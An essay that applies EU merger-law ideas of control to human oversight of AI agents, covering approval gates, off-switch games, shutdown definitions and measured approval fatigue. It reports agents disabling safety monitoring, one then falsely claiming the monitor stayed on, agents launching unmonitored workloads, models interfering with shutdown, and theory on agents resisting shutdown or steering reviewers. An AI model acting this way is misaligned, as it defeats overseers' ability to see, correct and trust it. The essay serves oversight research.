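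Irreversibility alone is also a poor guide for some agents. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports Anthropic's finding that only a tiny fraction of agents' actions had irreversible consequences, such as sending messages to people outside. Approving every irreversible action should therefore take little time for most agents. But the AI secretary does little except send messages, so the research leader would do better to approve only a narrower class, perhaps those that contain unpublished results or commit her group to new work. The Commission makes a similar adjustment when it asks how important investment is in a particular market.

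The market-specific decisions correspond to choices that matter in the agent's field. For a secretary, they include who may learn what. For an agent that runs chemistry experiments, they would include which substances it may make. No general list can cover these choices, so someone who knows the field has to add them.

Together, these powers would give a person something close to positive sole control over an agent. A single power is less likely to be enough to control an agent than to control a company. A parent company that controls only the budget can usually rely on accountants and banks to hold the managers to it. A person who approves an agent's plan has no such help unless someone has built it, and without limits on credentials the agent may be able to depart from the plan entirely.

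### Routine steps with strategic effects

The catalogue works for companies because their strategic decisions are usually easy to recognise. They appear on a board's agenda, often once a year. An agent's important decisions may look like all its others. In the first vending machine experiment, Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. Each sale was trivial, and no single step that month amounted to a decision to run the shop at a loss.

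OpenAI reported more serious cases in October 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), two of its agents had weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while doing ordinary coding work. One had earlier been told not to send messages during a search, and treated this as a reason to suppress automatic alerts to the security team. The other was making a program match a reference version, and removed the monitor to do so. It then falsely told the user that it had left the monitor in place. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, and read a routine instruction as permission to weaken them.

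OpenAI has no satisfying explanation so far. It suggests that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too doggedly but is not trying to escape supervision. For control, the agent's motive matters less than what the decision was about. When people cannot see what an agent is doing, every other power they hold over it is weaker, because they cannot refuse a plan or replace a model over something they never learn about. Most people would call a decision that affects this visibility a strategic one, but nobody asked a human to make it because the task was routine.

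The second case also shows how a specific rule can turn into a general declaration. Zorz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that another agent had told this one never to disable the monitor. When this agent passed the job to a subagent, a helper working under it, it loosened the requirement to "as appropriate" to the reference code. Both agents then took the looser wording as permission. A person who had approved the original rule would have had real influence over the first agent but almost none over the second.

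A defender of the catalogue can reply that officials were always meant to class decisions by their effect, not their appearance. Merger law already does this for acquisitions. If a buyer gains control through a series of share purchases within a reasonably short time, the European Commission treats them all as one acquisition, rather than looking only at the purchase that gave the buyer control. It can also treat several acquisitions between the same parties within two years as one, to stop them avoiding review by selling a business in parts.

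Something similar is possible for agents. OpenAI has built a monitor that checks an agent's whole course of action for signs that the agent is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user. A monitor like this for the vending machine could have added up the discounts and called someone in before the end of the month.

The reply is right, but it makes the task much harder. Merger officials can study the contracts while the parties wait to complete the deal. An approval gate has to classify an action within moments, before the action has any effect. Gardhouse and colleagues make a related objection to emergency kill switches, which shut a system down after certain triggering events. Someone has to specify those events in advance, and agents in novel situations will often do things that nobody foresaw.

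### Who classes the decisions

Somebody also has to classify the decisions. In the OpenAI cases the agents did this themselves, when they considered whether the monitoring should stay on and came to the wrong answer. That is a good reason not to leave the classification to the agent whose powers are at stake, just as a company would not let its managers decide which of their own decisions the shareholders may see.

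Developers often give the job to another model. Anthropic uses a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, to decide which of an agent's actions to block, and it says the classifier would have blocked the deletion of the old branches. OpenAI requires an automated reviewer for all internal use of its coding agent. Zorz reports that before October the company already expected this reviewer to block attempts to get around security measures, yet neither of the two runs was stopped automatically. OpenAI has since given the reviewer specific instructions about monitoring. The company did not rate either case at its highest severity level, the only one that alerts its security team at once, so people had to reclassify the events afterward. Anthropic's figures on how people and agents divide decisions also depend on a classifier, which listed the "meaningful" decisions and sorted them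 into planning and execution.

In merger law, companies first classify their own deals, but they do so under threat of a fine, and the Commission and the courts can overrule them. AI developers face less oversight. Gardhouse and colleagues note that under the AI Act, providers assess the risk level of their own systems, and someone outside has to check the assessment only in limited circumstances. These assessments cover whole systems, and there is usually no outside check on a single action by an agent.

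People cannot classify every action themselves without losing the benefit of having an agent. They can still keep the power to set the rules for classifying, and the catalogue for agents should include that power. A shareholders' agreement can list the matters that managers must bring to the shareholders, and the managers cannot rewrite the list. Similarly, the research leader could let a classifier sort the messages but decide herself what it must hold back. She would need to check regularly a sample of the messages it let through, and the agent must have no means of changing the classifier. This is the same division as in a full-function joint venture, with the classifier in the venture's role and the research leader in the parent's. It will work only if she has the time and knowledge to judge the sample.

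Any action that reduces people's ability to observe, limit or stop an agent should count as strategic, however small it looks. Such actions can go on the list without a forecast of what the agent will meet. This rule would have covered both of OpenAI's cases, since it does not depend on guessing why an agent might switch off an alert. But it would miss another problem that Zorz reports, which is that OpenAI's agents have several times started other workloads without any monitoring. The company could still observe those agents as well as before, but it could not observe the workloads they had started.

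OpenAI now plans to close this gap by requiring a safety case for every category of work its agents launch. A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, and here it would have to show that monitoring is adequate. OpenAI intends to terminate automatically any work that falls short, so a classifier would no longer have to recognise each dangerous step. Someone would still have to judge whether each safety case was good enough, and for now that is presumably OpenAI.

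## When the power to block amounts to control

Under EU merger law, the power to block a company's strategic decisions can be enough to control it, even without the power to make them. Many people who oversee AI agents have only this kind of power. They can refuse an action or switch the agent off, but they leave the agent to decide what to propose. Whether they are in control depends largely on what happens after they say no.

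### Control through deadlock

Suppose one shareholder has 50% of a company's votes, five others have 10% each, and every decision needs more than half the votes. The large shareholder cannot pass a budget alone, but it can block one, because the other five have only half the votes between them. None of the five can block a budget alone, since the large shareholder needs the support of only one of them to reach 60%.

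The European Commission gives this as a typical case of negative sole control. Another is when a supermajority rule leaves only one shareholder able to block strategic decisions. In both cases the shareholder can produce a deadlock, and the Commission treats that power as decisive influence. A parent in a 50–50 joint venture has the same level of influence, but it has to reach agreement with one particular partner. The large shareholder in the example can look for support from any of the five, and it is the only one that has to notify the Commission of the deal.

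A shareholder who can cause deadlock has power because a company cannot go on for long without decisions. The managers need a budget, so they have a reason to draft one that the shareholder will accept. The shareholder may therefore shape every budget for years without voting against one. The strength of this power depends on what happens if nobody agrees. If the company's statutes allow last year's budget to carry over, managers who were happy with it have little reason to give way.

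### Vetoes that only protect an investment

Many minority shareholders have vetoes that do not give them control. An investor with 15% of a company may be able to stop it from issuing new shares that would reduce the investor's portion of the profits, but still have no say in what the company sells or whom it hires. The European Commission regards vetoes over changes to the statutes, increases or decreases in capital, and liquidation as normal protection for minority shareholders. These decisions concern the essence of the company, not its business policy. A right to prevent a joint venture from being sold or wound up therefore does not give its holder joint control.

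Governments can also have blocking powers over a company without controlling it. The Commission does not treat powers that a state uses as a public authority to protect the public interest as control, as long as they have neither the aim nor the effect of giving the state decisive influence over the company. An aviation regulator that can ground an airline's planes does not control the airline. By the same reasoning, a regulator that could order a dangerous AI system offline would not control it.

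UK law gives even a strategic veto less weight than EU law does. It recognises a level of control, called material influence, below the power to determine a company's policy. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) cites the right to veto proposed policies as a form of influence, and says that de facto control requires the ability to determine policy. The large shareholder in the example would have control under EU law, but in the UK its veto alone would normally show only material influence. The authority can review either level of control, and it accepts that there is no "bright line" between them.

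Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, but most of its formal rights were ordinary investor protections, and it could not appoint a director. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 without notifying Microsoft in advance. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI employee who wanted one, and four days after the dismissal OpenAI announced his return. The Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

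### Approval gates and stop buttons

An approval gate is similar to a strategic veto. If the research leader is asleep when the AI secretary proposes an email, the email isn't sent until she approves it. A stop button can't produce this kind of deadlock, because the agent sends the email unless she notices a problem and stops it.

The gate may even bring her close to positive control, since she can keep refusing the agent's drafts until it writes the email she wants. But this takes up her time, and an agent that keeps rewording a request may eventually get her to approve it. A manager who kept resubmitting the same rejected budget would probably be fired, but the agent has little to lose by trying again.

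Merger law gives a reason to doubt the common claim that people control an AI system if they can switch it off. Under that law, an investor's power to veto a company's liquidation does not show control. The parallel is not exact, because the veto keeps a company open while an off switch closes something down. A right to force a company into liquidation would be closer. But the reason for discounting the veto seems to apply to an off switch too, since both powers concern whether something continues, not what it does in the meantime. If the research leader can only switch the AI secretary off, she has to choose between all of its work and none of it, and she may well put up with one indiscreet email a month to keep the other thousand.

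The power to close a company can influence its managers because they want to keep their jobs. The power to shut down an AI agent is less likely to influence the agent. If the agent is indifferent to shutdown, the threat gives it no reason to behave better. If it tries to avoid shutdown, it might behave better, but it might also hide what it is doing or interfere with the shutdown mechanism. The threat of shutdown is therefore a poor way to govern an agent's conduct, although the ability to shut it down is valuable in an emergency.

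An off switch gives more control if it can stop one task while the others keep running, and if someone can restart the stopped task with new instructions. The research leader could then use it to reject a particular decision. This works only if the agent obeys, the stop arrives in time and stopping leaves things safe.

### Why an agent would accept a veto

In a 1951 radio lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Later researchers pointed out that a machine might have a reason to prevent this even if nobody had given it an instinct for self-preservation, because a machine with almost any goal is less likely to achieve it once switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do when switched off.

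*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studied when a machine would let a human switch it off. In the paper's model, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. A perfect human, who always knows the action's value, allows it when it is good and stops it when it is bad. A fallible human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*.

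| The robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a perfect human | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Ask a human who errs with probability *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −10*e* | 6 − 10*e* |

Asking a perfectly rational human is worth 4 more than acting at once, because the robot learns from her answer whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with this aim never does worse by deferring to such a human, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could turn out good or bad.

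If the human errs with probability *e*, asking her is worth 6 − 10*e* and acting without asking is worth 2, so the robot stops deferring once she errs more than 40% of the time. If she decides by tossing a coin, asking is worth only 1, because her decision gives the robot no information about whether it should act.

The 40% threshold is also the chance that the robot would be wrong if it acted alone. Whenever gains and losses are equal and an action is more likely to be good than bad, the robot defers as long as the human errs less often than it would. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, it stops deferring to anyone who errs more than 5% of the time. If it is certain, it bypasses the human when there is any chance that she will err.

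Sometimes this is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But the robot would behave in the same way if its confidence were misplaced. In this model, the human's veto lasts only while her judgement is useful by the robot's estimate, whereas a shareholder's veto does not lapse when the managers decide that they are better judges of the market.

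Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knows too little about what people want is not much use to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. They conclude that it will probably be harder to give AI systems a reason to accept oversight as the systems' decisions become more complex.

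### What later models changed

The original game assumes, for simplicity, that the human errs mainly when little is at stake and that her decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot could learn this elsewhere, for instance from her old emails, it might disable the switch first and then find out whether the action was good. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped the assumption about human error. It worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, and found that the choice depends on only five statistics.

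*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an agent may have a reason to resist shutdown even if it shares the human's aims, because each may know things the other does not. The AI secretary may have read a whole correspondence while the research leader has seen only the last message. If she would refuse a good reply because she lacks the context, the agent has a reason not to ask her, even if her judgement is sound given what she can see.

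*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) also counts the burden of asking and overseeing, as well as the loss when a human stops a good action. If each request in the numerical example reduced the payoff by 1, the robot would stop deferring at an error rate of 30% instead of 40%. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the original model to many steps. At each step, its agent chooses whether to act or ask, and it can learn to ask when the risks are high and act alone when it is safe.

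*The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes, less hopefully, that a human veto stays safe only to the extent that the agent treats it as a correction of its own mistakes or of its picture of what people want. If the agent treats the veto as interference, it has a constant incentive to make people less likely to use it. It could do this without tampering with the off switch, for example by describing its plans in reassuring terms or asking for approval when the reviewer is busy.

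Real agents may not reason like the robot in the game, so these results do not predict what any particular model will do. But Schlatter and colleagues found that some of the most advanced models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task, according to the summary in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026).

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct to guide its model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft ranks human control above finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Even after training, it would need evidence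 that the models accept shutdown when it conflicts with their task.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes how a very capable agent might remain under constraints. It might value accepting them, which is the aim of Microsoft's rule, but that requires solving the problem of giving an AI system the right values. The system's architecture might make the constraints impossible to get around, though nobody has shown how to do this for an agent far more capable than people. Or the agent might not be capable enough to escape, which offers little reassurance about more capable agents. The paper also leaves open the possibility that an agent might come to endorse the constraints through its own reasoning, because it needs people's trust.

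### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An agent that always obeys may still leave people without control, for instance if it deceives them about when to stop it. AI researchers use the word "corrigible" for an agent that tolerates or assists correction, does not deceive its programmers and preserves their ability to shut it down. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, turned much of this idea into a precise definition for the case of a single shutdown request. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

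- **Obedience:** if the human requests shutdown, the agent shuts down with probability 1. This covers requests that the human would never in fact make.
- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information available to her, letting it continue would be worse for her than stopping it.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down would not leave the human with an expected loss, measured against an acceptable baseline.

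An agent that meets all three conditions provably will not leave the human worse off than the baseline, on average. When continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so the overall result is at least as good as always stopping. Caution ensures that always stopping is acceptable.

An agent could obey every request and keep its overseer fully informed, but make itself so indispensable that she would never want to stop it. She would still have a veto, but the consequences would be too severe for her to use it. The requirement of caution rules this out. Merger law has no such requirement, so a shareholder can have negative control even if a deadlock would ruin both the company and the shareholder.

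Obedience also has to extend to any subagents. Carey and Everitt distinguish the agent's decision to comply from the shutdown itself, because an agent may have handed its work to subagents that carry on without it. The agent would then have complied in good faith, but the work would continue. OpenAI's agents have started other workloads without monitoring, so an operator could have this problem even with an agent that never resists.

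An agent could also shut down at the right times without following instructions. Carey and Everitt imagine a chatbot that manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what the user wants. The chatbot works out what the user really wants and does the opposite of what was asked, so it stops exactly when it should. They call this agent "shutdown aligned". It responds to its user, but the user has no power over it, just as customers have no power over the restaurant that cooks what they want.

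The test for power is to ask what would happen if the human changed her mind. If the user now simply wants the chatbot to obey, its behaviour is worth −1 to her, whereas shutting down would have been worth 0. An obedient agent with a vigilant overseer passes this test, as long as changing her mind does not make the overseer less vigilant. The test resembles merger law's requirement of a possibility of decisive influence, since both depend on what someone could bring about and not only on whether things have gone well so far.

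The definition is hard to meet. Vigilance and caution both depend on what is truly good for the human, and a designer who could write that down would have much less need for instructions. Carey and Everitt found that none of the earlier methods they examined makes an agent fully shutdown instructable without strong assumptions. Vigilance depends on the overseer as well as the agent, so a developer cannot certify an agent as controllable without knowing who will oversee it.

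### Stopping in time

OpenAI has built a way to stop agents that does not depend on their obedience. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs in which its research models run and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to a Chinese news report from November 2026, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统*, other models monitor the reasoning and actions of the models in training. Depending on the risk, they can raise an alert or pause a job directly. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses the request.

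The agent cannot take another step without the model, so stopping it does not require its cooperation. Control Room also refuses requests by default if it breaks down or if someone switches it off or tampers with it. Control Room is therefore more like a shareholder's veto than an ordinary stop button, because the work needs a permission that can lapse. But a fault in Control Room can halt research that nobody wanted to stop.

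The delay is at most 35 seconds. 凤凰网 attributes it to a layer of software that stores recent permission checks, and reports that OpenAI is working towards an immediate stop. In 35 seconds, the AI secretary, which handles dozens of items an hour, might send one more email, but the delay could be far too long for an agent that can delete files with a single command. The time before anyone decides to intervene may matter more, since noticing a problem can take much longer. Control Room also blocks only the model's output, so a program the agent has already started might continue to run.

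The system covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research. Its public products rely on separate arrangements for taking models offline and responding to emergencies. The research leader therefore cannot assume that anyone could stop her AI secretary within 35 seconds, even if it ran on an OpenAI model.

### Stopping safely

An agent that obeys a shutdown order immediately can still cause harm by stopping. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system that runs an electricity network, where simply cutting the system's power might be dangerous. They suggest that, ideally, an agent being shut down should stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. For the network, this could require trained operators who are ready to take over and an agent that keeps the supply stable during the handover.

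*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, since different behaviour may be desirable in different cases. It also drops an earlier requirement that an agent never try to cause its own shutdown. If an agent's actions would lead to a catastrophe, people may want it to ask to be shut down.

The AI Act's rule on stopping high-risk systems safely does not apply yet. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU has delayed the obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Many agents will not count as high-risk.

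Approval gates can make safe stopping easier because they block an action before it has any effect, but this depends on where in a task they come. Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's patient records to a new system. If a person refuses approval before the move starts, the old system keeps working. Refusing halfway through could leave records split between the two systems, with doctors unable to find the ones they need. The person at that later gate could still refuse, but would be under strong pressure to approve whatever the agent proposed next.

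## Control in fact: measuring whether human review changes anything

A shareholder with 40% of a company's votes can have de facto sole control if enough of the other shareholders stay away from meetings, and officials test for this by studying attendance records. Human review of an AI agent's actions needs a similar test, because a reviewer can have full power to refuse actions while paying very little attention to them.

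### Winning with less than half the votes

The European Commission treats a minority shareholder as having sole control if it is highly likely to win a majority at shareholders' meetings. The Commission starts with the size of the shareholder's stake and who attended meetings in previous years. If the shareholder always attends, its share of the votes cast is its share of all votes divided by the turnout. When motions need a simple majority of the votes cast, it wins alone whenever that share is more than half.

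A shareholder with 40% of all votes casts 40 of every 70 votes, or 57%, when turnout is 70%. At 80% turnout, it casts exactly half and can't pass a motion alone. In general, the shareholder has a majority only if turnout is below twice its stake. Turnout includes the shareholder's own votes, so a rise from 70% to 80% requires attendance among the other shareholders to go from half to two-thirds.

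Officials also forecast turnout, because last year's may not continue. The purchase itself can change who attends, for instance if small shareholders who distrust the new owner start coming to meetings. Officials then consider the other shareholders one by one. If the remaining shares are widely dispersed, nobody else has many votes, and opposition is hard to organise. Another large shareholder could be a counterweight, but probably not if it has family or business ties to the first. Officials also consider whether that shareholder's interest in the company is strategic or only financial.

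### Electrabel and Marine Harvest

In 2009 the Commission fined Electrabel, a Belgian electricity company, €20 million for taking control in this way before the Commission had cleared it. The target was Compagnie Nationale du Rhône (CNR), a French public company that produces electricity on the Rhône. According to the General Court (2012), Electrabel completed its purchases on 23 December 2003, which gave it 49.95% of CNR's capital and 47.92% of the votes. French law reserved the majority of both for public bodies, so Electrabel could not have bought a majority.

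Officials looked at attendance between 2000 and 2003 and concluded that 47.92% of the votes would have been a majority at CNR's meetings, JD Supra reports. By the formula above, that share is a majority whenever turnout is below about 96%. As further evidence, the Commission said that Electrabel was CNR's only industrial shareholder and had taken over the French utility EDF's role in running the power plants and marketing the electricity (quoted in Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert*, 2009).

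Electrabel did not approach the Commission until August 2007, when it asked for an opinion on whether it had de facto sole control. In its formal notification of March 2008, it stated that it had gained control during 2007. The judges upheld the fine. They were not persuaded by the French law on public ownership, which determined who had to own most of CNR but not who would win its votes. The deal turned out to be harmless to competition, but this made no decisive difference.

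Mondaq's *EU General Court upholds €20 million fine imposed on Electrabel* summarizes the court's test as whether the shareholder is "virtually certain" of a majority at future meetings. The difference between this and the Commission's "highly likely" may be small, even though "virtually certain" sounds stricter, because the same court cited Electrabel for "highly likely" in its later judgment on Marine Harvest, reproduced by Lexxion.

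Marine Harvest, a Norwegian salmon farmer, bought 48.5% of its competitor Morpol on 18 December 2012, according to the European Commission's *Case No COMP/M.7184* (2014). Each share had one vote, and most motions needed only a simple majority of the shares present, so Marine Harvest would win unless turnout reached 97%. The other shares were widely dispersed, and past attendance at shareholder meetings had been low enough to give Marine Harvest a stable majority, as the law firm White & Case (2014) explains.

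Three days after the purchase, Marine Harvest told the Commission that it would not use its votes until the Commission had decided on the deal. But the General Court held that the mere possibility of exercising control was enough, whether or not Marine Harvest used it (Wolters Kluwer's *Beware of “gun jumping”*). The Commission fined the company €10 million for failing to notify the purchase beforehand and another €10 million for going ahead without clearance (Mondaq, 2017). Marine Harvest lost its last appeal in March 2020.

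### The effective veto rate

A reviewer at an approval gate starts from the opposite position to Electrabel's. She has full formal control, since the agent can't act without her approval, but she may not be paying attention when she gives it. If she clicks "approve" without reading, the agent's proposal passes as easily as a large shareholder's motion does when the other shareholders don't attend the meeting.

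One way to express her power in fact is an effective veto rate, the chance that she stops a harmful action which the agent proposes. It has three factors:

effective veto rate = chance that she notices the harm × chance that she then rejects the action in time × chance that the agent then obeys

No law or technical standard uses this measure, but an operator can test each of its factors.

Suppose an agent proposes 20 harmful actions among many harmless ones. The reviewer reads 10% of all requests carefully and catches 80% of the harmful ones she reads. She always rejects those in time, and the agent obeys 99% of her refusals. Her effective veto rate is 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.99, or about 8%, so on average she stops about 1.6 of the 20 harmful actions.

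Making the agent more obedient would hardly help here. Its developer could already truthfully advertise 99% obedience, and perfect obedience would stop only another 0.016 of an action. If the reviewer read twice as many requests, she would stop another 1.6. Choosing better which requests to read would help even more. If the tenth that she reads included half of the harmful requests, she would stop about eight in total.

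This measure may miss control that a reviewer has but doesn't use. Marine Harvest promised not to vote and still had control, so perhaps a reviewer who could read every request has control even if she reads none. But merger law requires the possibility of exercising influence to be effective, and for many reviewers it isn't. If the research leader's AI secretary sends 40 emails an hour and she needs two minutes to judge each one, reviewing an hour of its work would take her 80 minutes.

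A reviewer who gets three requests a day and approves them unread has control by the logic of merger law, even though she isn't using it, and a court might reasonably hold her responsible for the result. But anyone who depends on her to prevent harm still has to judge from her record whether she will.

Merger law also has the advantage of a natural threshold, since a motion needs more than half the votes to pass. An effective veto rate has no such threshold. Stopping 60% of indiscreet emails might be good enough for the research leader, but stopping 60% of fraudulent transfers would not be enough for a bank.

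### What approval records show

Much of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's models through its API. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run on full auto-approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

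Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for people who had used it for around ten sessions, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes within three months, though the median stretch stayed at about 45 seconds.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, take these results to mean that oversight changes form as users gain experience but does not disappear. That is a fair reading, but the new form is weaker. Instead of approving actions in advance, these users now rely on interrupting the agent, which works only if they notice a problem before it does damage. The rise in interruptions doesn't show that they notice more problems, since they may now be interrupting mistakes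 they would once have refused to approve. Part of the shift may also be due to Claude Code's default setting, which asked for approval of every action and which many people may simply have disliked.

By August 2026, Anthropic had more direct evidence that people were not reading permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of them. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point either bypassed the checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. Once a user switches off an approval gate, its effective veto rate is zero, however attentive the user is.

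The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans. They seem to exercise judgement when the question is important enough, which fits the idea that controllers should keep the strategic decisions. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another, so the 39% does not measure how much harm they prevented. An agent also may not follow the plan it presents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

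Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents that deleted, overwrote or leaked files, or could have done so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had turned on what programmers call "YOLO mode" to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the approval prompt contained too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows anything in the script, so even a reviewer who reads the request carefully could miss the harm.

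Public reports can't show how common these failures are, because people rarely post on forums about a deletion they caught in time. The reports do show that the first factor in the effective veto rate depends on what is in the prompt as well as who reads it.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in 11,429 reviews, made over seven months by 400 people, of code that AI agents submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenths, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

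Another explanation for the rising approval is that the agents got better. Yu and colleagues found that the proposed changes had not become smaller, and that approval of human-written code in the same projects had fallen, so the reviewers had not become lenient about everything. They favour habituation mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But better agents would also produce this pattern, because reviewers have less to say about good code. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality directly, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if quality had improved.

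Anthropic ran a controlled test that avoids this problem. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for.

Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. Early in a session they refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they refused only about 5%. At that rate, a reviewer would stop one of the 20 harmful actions in the invented example.

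The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been more careless than real users. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the commands were meant to be easy to recognise. Anthropic was also making a case for auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks most actions in place of the user, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Even if the testers' block rate were three times the reported figure, they would have let most of the dangerous commands through.

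### A good agent or an inattentive reviewer

If a log shows that a person approved 99% of an agent's requests, the agent may rarely propose anything harmful, or the person may not be reading the requests. The rejection rate isn't enough to tell which, because it depends on both how many requests are harmful and how many of those the reviewer catches. The following invented example compares two reviewers and assumes that neither ever rejects a harmless request.

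| | Good agent, attentive reviewer | Poor agent, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful requests | 10 | 100 |
| Harmful requests rejected | 10 | 10 |
| Rejection rate | 1% | 1% |
| Harmful actions carried out | 0 | 90 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | 50 | 5 |

An operator can test a reviewer by mixing requests it knows to be wrong with the agent's real ones, and intercepting these planted errors before they can take effect. Since the operator knows how many it planted, the share the reviewer catches is a direct estimate of her attention. The operator can also use that share to estimate how many of the agent's real requests are harmful. If she catches 10% of the planted errors and rejects 1% of real requests, then about 10% of the real requests were probably harmful.

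A third possible explanation for a low rejection rate is that the agent already works within rules the reviewer has set, so she rarely needs to refuse. Similarly, a shareholder with a veto may rarely use it because managers draft budgets the shareholder will accept. Planted errors would show whether the reviewer is attentive, but to find out whether her rules cause the agent's good behavior, the operator would have to change them and see whether the agent's proposals change too.

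Small trials can show that a reviewer misses most errors, but they can't rank good reviewers. If she catches 5 of 50 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. If the planted errors are cruder than the agent's real ones, her score will overstate how well she catches real errors. She may also read more carefully once she knows about the planted errors, which is welcome, but her score is then little guide to how well colleagues who don't know about them review.

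Operators should also plant only errors that competent people agree are errors, because a reviewer who approves a disputed action may be attentive and simply disagree. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), three AI models playing reviewers with different attitudes to risk labelled 125 actions by a coding agent, and they agreed only moderately on which were too risky to run without approval. The most relaxed reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the most cautious called 45 safe.

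Planted errors test only whether the reviewer notices and refuses. The operator also has to test whether the agent obeys a refusal, for example by refusing harmless requests at random and checking that the agent doesn't reach the same result by another route. For a stop button, the operator also has to measure how long the agent takes to stop.

### Classing an agent by its approval log

A recent proposal for banks comes close to the Commission's method. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each agent a standard profile that states what it may do, how independently, and on what evidence. Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. The September draft sorts agents into five tiers of autonomy. At tier T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks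 for help when it is unsure or meets a defined hazard.

An agent qualifies for T2 only if its log shows that people take time over their approvals and sometimes edit or reject what it proposes. If the log shows reflexive acceptance, the agent belongs in T3, even if its settings require approval. Suppose a loan agent needs a loan officer's approval for each entry it makes in a bank's records, and the officer approves every entry within two seconds and has never changed one. Formally, the officer decides, but Hsu and colleagues would class the agent as one that works alone and occasionally asks for help. The Commission did much the same with CNR when it looked at who would win the votes rather than who had to own the majority.

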